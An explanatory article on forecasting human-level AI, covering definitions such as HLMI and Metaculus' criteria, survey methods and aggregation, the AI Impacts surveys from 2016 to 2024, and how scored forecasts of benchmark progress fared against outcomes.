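# Forecasting human-level AI, and why jumps in capability keep surprising experts

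## What is being forecast, and what counts as a surprise?

Forecasting human-level AI means estimating when artificial intelligence will match people across most or all tasks. Researchers and companies often call such AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some pool the predictions of volunteers on forecasting websites, and others extrapolate test results or model how much computing power developers will have. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved earlier over the past five years.

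Forecasters have also had to revise their views of narrower abilities, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, because many of these arrived at dates they had thought unlikely. Whether this shows that a forecast was bad depends on exactly what the forecaster was predicting and how much probability they had put on other dates.

### Definitions of human-level AI

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its surveys use two definitions, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives in full. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to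 set aside work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The forecasting website Metaculus, where volunteers enter predictions and revise them as often as they like, ties its definitions to particular tests. Its easier target is "weakly general" AI. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets four conditions for a single software system:

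- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and try to tell it from a person, at the standard of a chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize (silver level).
- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
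- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or report its progress during the game. This rules out a combination of four specialised programs. Metaculus' harder question, on the first "general" AI system, requires passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who actively try to expose the machine, high competence on questions from many fields, and robotic skill.

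| Target | What has to be possible | Physical work? | One system for everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | No |
| "Weakly general" AI | Turing test, Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | No | Yes |
| "General" AI | Harder Turing test, expert questions, robotics | Yes | Yes |

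A program that converses convincingly, resolves the pronouns, passes the mathematics paper and finishes the game would be weakly general. But it could not wire a house or operate on a patient, so it would fall short of HLMI, of full automation of labour and probably of Metaculus' "general" AI too. Conversely, a thousand specialised machines that together outdid people at everything would amount to HLMI, though none of them need be a unified system. The weakly general conditions also restrict training data, so a model that had read a few dozen SAT papers on the internet would fail them, however good its mathematics.

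In the 2023 survey, respondents' 50% date for full automation of labour fell 69 years after their 50% date for HLMI. The two milestones look almost interchangeable, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question first asked them to estimate when four particular occupations would be automated, and then when a job that they expected to be among the last would be. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have pushed their answers later, though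 nobody has shown that this accounts for decades of difference.

Readers can also misunderstand what the survey asked people to forecast. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but this contradicts the survey's instruction to think of feasibility. Still, the distinction between capability and deployment is real. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's own forecasts, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately estimates the delay before AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, with a 50% chance that this takes less than ten years. Someone who expects the capability in 2034 may therefore agree with someone who expects the economic upheaval in 2044.

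Under a loose enough definition, human-level AI already exists. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI exists now. The poll is too small to settle what the field believes, but it shows that "when will AGI arrive?" has no single answer until someone fixes the criteria. However, Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

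### Medians, intervals and calibration

Unlike a single date, a probabilistic forecast shows how sure the forecaster is, because it spreads 100% of probability over the possible dates. It usually takes the form of a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. An interval runs between two points on the curve, such as 25% and 75%. That interval contains half the probability, so the forecaster expects the true date to fall outside it as often as inside.

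In August 2025, the roughly 1,700 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a combined median of 19 April 2027, with quartiles at 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030. The forecast had a longer tail toward later dates, with the lower quartile about 15 months before the median, the upper quartile more than three years after it, and 2.3% of the probability beyond the year 2200. Timeline forecasts commonly have this shape because there is a limit to how early an event can happen but not to how late.

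Surveys have to build such curves from a few answers per respondent. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied probabilities. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged everyone's curves year by year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

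Averaging forecasts can produce a median year that no respondent would give. Suppose one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 2035, though one respondent expects HLMI well before then and the other well after.

A forecaster is calibrated if things they give a probability of, say, 20% happen about 20% of the time. This can only be judged over many forecasts, because when an event with a 20% forecast happens, the forecaster may still have been exactly right about the odds. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Almost no forecasts of human-level AI have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among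 the field's main weaknesses, so researchers have to judge forecasters by their record on nearer and smaller questions.

### Measuring surprise

Two numbers measure how surprising an outcome was under a given forecast. One is the outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution, which also gives the direction of the error. For a date, a low percentile means the event came early. The other is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Statisticians often express that probability *p* as −log₂ *p*, in bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise and each halving of the probability adds another.

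In an invented example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate at the start of 2026 when an AI system will first translate a whole novel to a publisher's standard. Both give the end of 2030 as their median date.

| Year | Ana: in that year | Ana: by year's end | Ben: in that year | Ben: by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2027 | 8% | 12% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2028 | 13% | 25% | 4% | 5% |
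| 2029 | 13% | 38% | 15% | 20% |
| 2030 | 12% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2031 | 10% | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| 2032 | 8% | 68% | 12% | 87% |
| 2033 | 7% | 75% | 6% | 93% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% | 7% | 100% |

The translation appears in 2027. Ana's and Ben's medians were both off by about three years. But Ana had given 2027 a probability of 8%, so the outcome falls between the 4th and 12th percentiles of her distribution and carries 3.6 bits of surprise. For Ben it falls below the 1st percentile and carries 7.6 bits, so he has good reason to ask what was wrong with his picture of the field.

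A forecaster cannot avoid surprise just by widening every interval. Ana's cautious forecast spread her probability so thinly that she would have scored 3.1 bits of surprise, against Ben's 1.7, if the translation had appeared in 2030.

Over many forecasts, the percentiles at which outcomes fall reveal systematic errors. For a calibrated forecaster, outcomes spread evenly, with about a tenth below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. If Ana dated fifty events and twenty of them came before her 12th percentile, where she should expect six, her forecasts would seem too late. If outcomes piled up at both ends, her intervals would be too narrow. The fifty results would be weaker evidence than fifty independent results, because a single year of rapid progress can bring many abilities forward together.

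### Kinds of surprise

Ana and Ben both thought to ask about the ability but misjudged its timing. Most claims that experts underestimated AI are about this kind of error. For example, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and concludes that most groups expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters can also err in the other direction, when an ability they thought was close fails to appear.

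An ability that nobody had forecast may also appear. Its arrival can't be assigned a percentile, because there is no forecast distribution to compare it with. Trends in other abilities give limited warning. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* illustrates this with old test results. An observer in 2013 might have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have told from them that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

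People easily confuse unexpected abilities with ones that appear suddenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves") with broad, continuous improvement ("rising tides"). The study found little sign of crashing waves in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering about 6,000 text-based work tasks. The sample excludes physical work and other tasks that a language model could not attempt. For the tasks it includes, the result suggests that an ability can improve steadily and still surprise people who had not been measuring it.

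A change in the rate of progress is more disruptive, because it shifts the dates of many abilities at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that development at the AI company Anthropic was already running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. At that speed, six years of progress would take three, so even if METR is right, the event in the pilot study has not yet occurred. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important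 evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Yardsticks for progress

Forecasters need a scale to judge how fast AI is progressing. They usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which developers score their systems. Benchmarks allow clean comparisons between models, but a system that scores well may not do as well at ordinary work, where problems are less tidy.

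A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with scores on the old one, so the trend line ends.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the break by combining many benchmarks into one score per AI system. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each system's capability, so two systems can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

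METR calculates an AI model's time horizon by measuring how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter version. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. Second Thoughts cautions that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the figure may overstate what a model can do in a job that involves colleagues, shifting goals and missing information.

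Forecasters can predict a value on such a scale instead of a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. An outcome at a high percentile of these forecasts means more progress than expected, whereas at a high percentile of a date forecast it means less. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, and METR added a result for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Only people who answered after that could have known the result, so a fair score has to account for the day each person answered.

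## When do experts expect human-level AI, and how much have their answers moved?

In AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2042, according to Portfolio. Researchers asked the same question in 2016 said 2061. But people in other polls, and researchers who answered a slightly different question in the same surveys, have given dates from the late 2020s to the next century. To interpret any of these dates, readers need to know who answered, what they were asked and how their answers were combined.

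### Polls before 2016

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, ran one of the first such polls in 1972 and published it in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach the intelligence of an adult human. Almost none expected it in less than 20 years. The rest split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The first two answers gave predicted dates of 1992 and 2022, so only the people who chose more than 50 years were right, unless the first version of ChatGPT counts as human-level AI.

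In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. Three years give a better sense of each respondent's confidence than a single year does. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of Müller and Bostrom's paper, gives the results for four groups.

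| Group | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) | 50% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| Everyone | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

People who attend conferences on AGI presumably take the idea more seriously than most, yet their median was only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The choice of average makes a bigger difference. For the whole sample, the median 50% year was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few respondents named years centuries away.

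The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't arrive, but when forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this outcome is almost no evidence against the respondents.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeated nearly the same questions four times, which makes its surveys the best record of how opinion has changed. Its definition of HLMI is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, since machines must do every task better and more cheaply than people. The shared abbreviation causes confusion. Sarma and colleagues, for example, attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to AI Impacts' results. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2061 of AI Impacts' first survey are dates for different achievements, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers grew more pessimistic.

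| Survey | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059 in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). Grace and colleagues later revised it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data. Either way, the HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022. It then came forward by 13 years in the next survey, a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys.

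The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinion, so the change in who was surveyed probably does not explain the jump in forecasts.

The jump was also uneven. Respondents' 10% date for HLMI moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027, while their 50% date moved by 13. On 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average. So the jump came mostly from researchers giving less weight to very late dates, rather than concluding that every ability on the way to HLMI was a decade closer.

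Respondents to the fourth survey moved the HLMI date another five years earlier. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* analyses the 1,580 responses left after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers responded, so their answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

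### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. No difference in wording between the two questions seems large enough to explain the 69-year gap between their 50% dates.

The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour have not always moved together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the full automation date moved about 25 years later. Someone who saw only the full automation forecasts in 2022 would have concluded that AI researchers were becoming more sceptical. Over the next year, the full automation date moved 48 years earlier.

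A second framing effect comes from the form of the answer: half the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities. In 2023, the group giving years reached a 50% chance after 17 years (around 2040), while the group giving probabilities reached it after 34 (around 2057). Respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups must have held much the same views despite their different answers.

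Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2047 date is therefore a compromise, and a different mix of questionnaires would have produced a different date. But the framing effect cannot explain the change since 2022, because even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts originally reported for both forms combined.

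### From individual answers to one curve

If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that respondent *i*'s fitted gamma curve gives to arrival by year *t*, then AI Impacts' aggregate forecast from *n* respondents is the average of their curves:

*F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n*

The choice of fitted curve can matter a great deal when a respondent's answers are all below 50%. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 40% within 50. A simple gamma curve, 1 − *e*^(−0.0102*t*), with *t* in years from now, passes close to all three points and reaches 50% after 68 years. But this person might suspect that HLMI will never exist. A curve that levels off at 60%, such as 0.6 × (1 − *e*^(−0.022*t*)), fits the answers about as well, but it reaches 50% after 81 years and never reaches 90%. AI Impacts' method excludes such curves, because every gamma curve eventually climbs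 to 100%.

Combining the researchers' curves also requires choosing between the mean and the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 90%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The mean is 46%, but the median is only 20%, because the two high answers pull up the mean while the median is the middle researcher's answer. Both are valid summaries, but they give very different impressions of what the group expects.

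Adamczewski reanalysed the surveys to see how much such choices matter. Combining the questions on tasks and occupations, he found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual summary of the 2023 survey gives a 50% chance by 2047. Including the occupations question explains part of the drop. But if the two questions have equal weight, the method of fitting or averaging must have lowered the figure too, since the average of 50% and any other probability is at least 25%.

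Published charts can also make researchers look more united than they are. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around the 2023 average is narrower than the 2022 band because a larger sample let them estimate the average more precisely. Individual opinions remained far apart. Only 10% of the 671 respondents asked said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Many respondents may have underestimated how much their colleagues' views varied.

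### Expert panels and forecasting crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, along with superforecasters for comparison. In the April and May 2026 round, it defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the arrival of AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

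Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. Someone who held that view and also gave 2050 as their conditional 50% date would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional 50% date would be later than 2050. News reports that omit the condition overstate the panel's confidence.

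As defined, the panel's target is easier than HLMI, which includes physical work. Yet the panel gave a later date in 2026 than AI Impacts' respondents had given in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute chose different people and combined their answers differently, so the two results don't show that experts have become more cautious. The panel's definition also refers to occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents have always given later dates for occupations than for tasks.

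The panel's organisers have had trouble with wording as well. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter objected that this misreports the answers. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The 23% is therefore not a probability of rapid progress, even if the two numbers are close.

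Metaculus forecasts show shorter-term swings because its volunteers can update them at any time. On its harder question, about the first "general" AI system, the median forecast in 2020 was around 2070. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to about 2031, but during 2025 it moved roughly two years later. Metaculus forecasters can see the crowd's current median before they enter their own forecasts, so a thousand predictions there contain less information than a thousand independent ones would.

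Some groups expect human-level AI much sooner. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 24.3% of the researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together with those who said it already existed, they make up two thirds of the sample. But 52.4% also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents must believe the breakthrough is imminent or has already happened. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which builds detailed models of AI progress, again expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

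### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

Sceptics often say that human-level AI has been 20 years away for as long as anyone has predicted it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this by collecting public predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people tend to predict AI will arrive in their own old age.

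The joke therefore has some basis, but most of the predictions fell outside the 20-year cluster. The collection also included only predictions that people had chosen to publish. Someone who expects human-level AI in 150 years has less reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 20, so published predictions may well be earlier than typical opinion. Michie avoided this problem by asking people himself, and around a third of them chose more than 50 years.

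AI Impacts' surveys allow a better test, because they put the same question to similar people over time. If HLMI were always 20 years away, the predicted date would move one year later every year. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and the remaining wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop were the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from researchers changing their minds.

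Still, 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so often among failed predictions. A sceptic could say that researchers have only now adopted the old prediction that human-level AI is about 20 years away. Later surveys can settle this. If researchers asked in 2030 still say 2042 or earlier, the wait is shrinking, whereas an answer near 2050 would mean that they again expect it in about 20 years.

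### Objections to asking AI researchers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered its survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. Critics suspect that people who rarely think about advanced AI ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Either bias would probably make the published dates too early.

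There is a bias in the other direction too. According to AI Impacts' own account in Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers see the most advanced systems first, and the heads of their companies expect much faster progress than the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

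AI Impacts has looked for such distortions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also notes that a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%, with no reported effort to measure nonresponse bias. The comparison shows that AI Impacts' method is better than a common alternative, but we still don't know what the missing 85% would have said. The mix of respondents can affect the results, since people who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

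Self-selection among respondents casts more doubt on the forecast dates than on how much those dates moved between surveys. It could explain the 13-year jump in 2023 only if the kind of people who chose to respond had changed sharply within a year. The five-year shift in 2024 is less certain because the response rate also fell.

Another objection is that respondents give the questions little thought, and there is good evidence for this. Rephrasing a question can double the wait people predict, which would be unlikely if they had worked out their answers beforehand. Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, data or computing power. They received surprisingly many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Random errors largely cancel out across more than a thousand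 respondents, but adding respondents doesn't remove an error that the wording causes in everyone.

Even a careful AI researcher may be a poor forecaster, because building AI systems takes different skills from predicting when others will build better ones. Grace and colleagues accept this and call their results one piece of the puzzle. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts supports the objection. So does the small gap between experts and superforecasters on the date of AGI, since neither group's knowledge seems to have led it to a very different answer. But their agreement doesn't show whether they are right. Their forecasts of nearer events are a more direct test, and many of those can now be checked.

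## How did scored forecasts of AI progress turn out?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, opened a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. By June 2022, the scores on two of the benchmarks were far above what the forecasters had thought likely.

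### The 2021 contest

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions for strong American high school students. Its creators tested it on some computer science students, who scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 uses short videos of everyday actions, and adversarial CIFAR-10 uses pictures altered slightly to fool the system.

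| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to almost double in a year, from 6.9%, but it rose sevenfold. They had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay from Planned Obsolescence. The MMLU result was also far out in the tail of their forecasts. The two vision results were nearer the edges than the middle, but within the range the forecasters had taken seriously.

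Steinhardt thought the MATH forecasts were too bold when he first saw them. The median forecast for June 2025 was about 52%, and he doubted that his own range would have reached even 50%. Minerva, a Google model, reached 50.3% three years before that date.

The size of the error was partly due to chance. Google published Minerva on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, though Google mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. If the contest had closed on 28 June, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

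Steinhardt considered whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, had published his own MATH forecast, and the result was even more of an outlier in his distribution than in the crowd's. Lifland later estimated a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if the software had let him enter any distribution.

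Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They used software without Hypermind's limits. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Arguably, the forecasters should still have spread their probability more widely. Few researchers had yet tried to do well on MATH, so an early score of 7% was weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. But MATH's creators had reported that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew, and thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. One person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

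Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the contest's forecasters. He expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and the forecasters had expected even faster progress than he had. He couldn't check this because researchers hadn't registered predictions.

AI Impacts' surveys offer indirect evidence. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write Python code for simple algorithms, such as a standard sorting method, around 2026, but it could do so in 2021. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, respondents still thought AI was years away from writing an essay for a high school history class. However, according to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated across all their milestones, and Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were much closer than his first ones.

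### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons and biological risks. They started with individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised their numbers, making their last changes a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They could win prizes for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

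By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. The last two columns below show those probabilities converted to bits of surprise.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters (bits) | AI experts (bits) |
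|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.4 | 3.5 |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. If the two groups' figures cover every date up to then, the superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by that time, and the experts about 9%.

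A single outcome with a forecast probability of 25% is not evidence of a forecasting mistake. Four progress questions that all came out on the high side are stronger evidence of one, but they are not independent tests, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved and two concerned mathematics.

The experts' lead was limited to AI. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also predicted far too much carbon capture from the air, and the experts' figure was almost twice the superforecasters'. Experts may expect more of the technologies they study, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI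 and less accurate on hydrogen.

Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's long-range AI questions. One or two confident people could shift the median of such a small group considerably.

The typical expert or superforecaster did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

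Superforecasters also expected human-level AI later than AI experts did. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. Both groups also forecast when a single system would be able to pass a hard Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

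The questions resolved so far don't show which of these views is right. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much long-run risk they saw from AI or anything else. The long-range forecasts also look hasty. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The wider group of experts gave 16% and 10%. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one, and Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent.

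### One-year forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 respondents were unusual in that most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
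|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
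| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the median respondent's five benchmark forecasts, two were nearly exact, two were clearly too low and one was somewhat too high. Epoch AI's conclusion that the median respondent was mostly right about benchmarks is a little generous. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the best score was 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

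Respondents also had different starting points. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers took several weeks to update the reference scores. A forecast of 40% could therefore mean a twentyfold improvement to one respondent and less than a doubling to another. The median forecast was still impressively close to the result, but it's hard to know what reasoning this supports.

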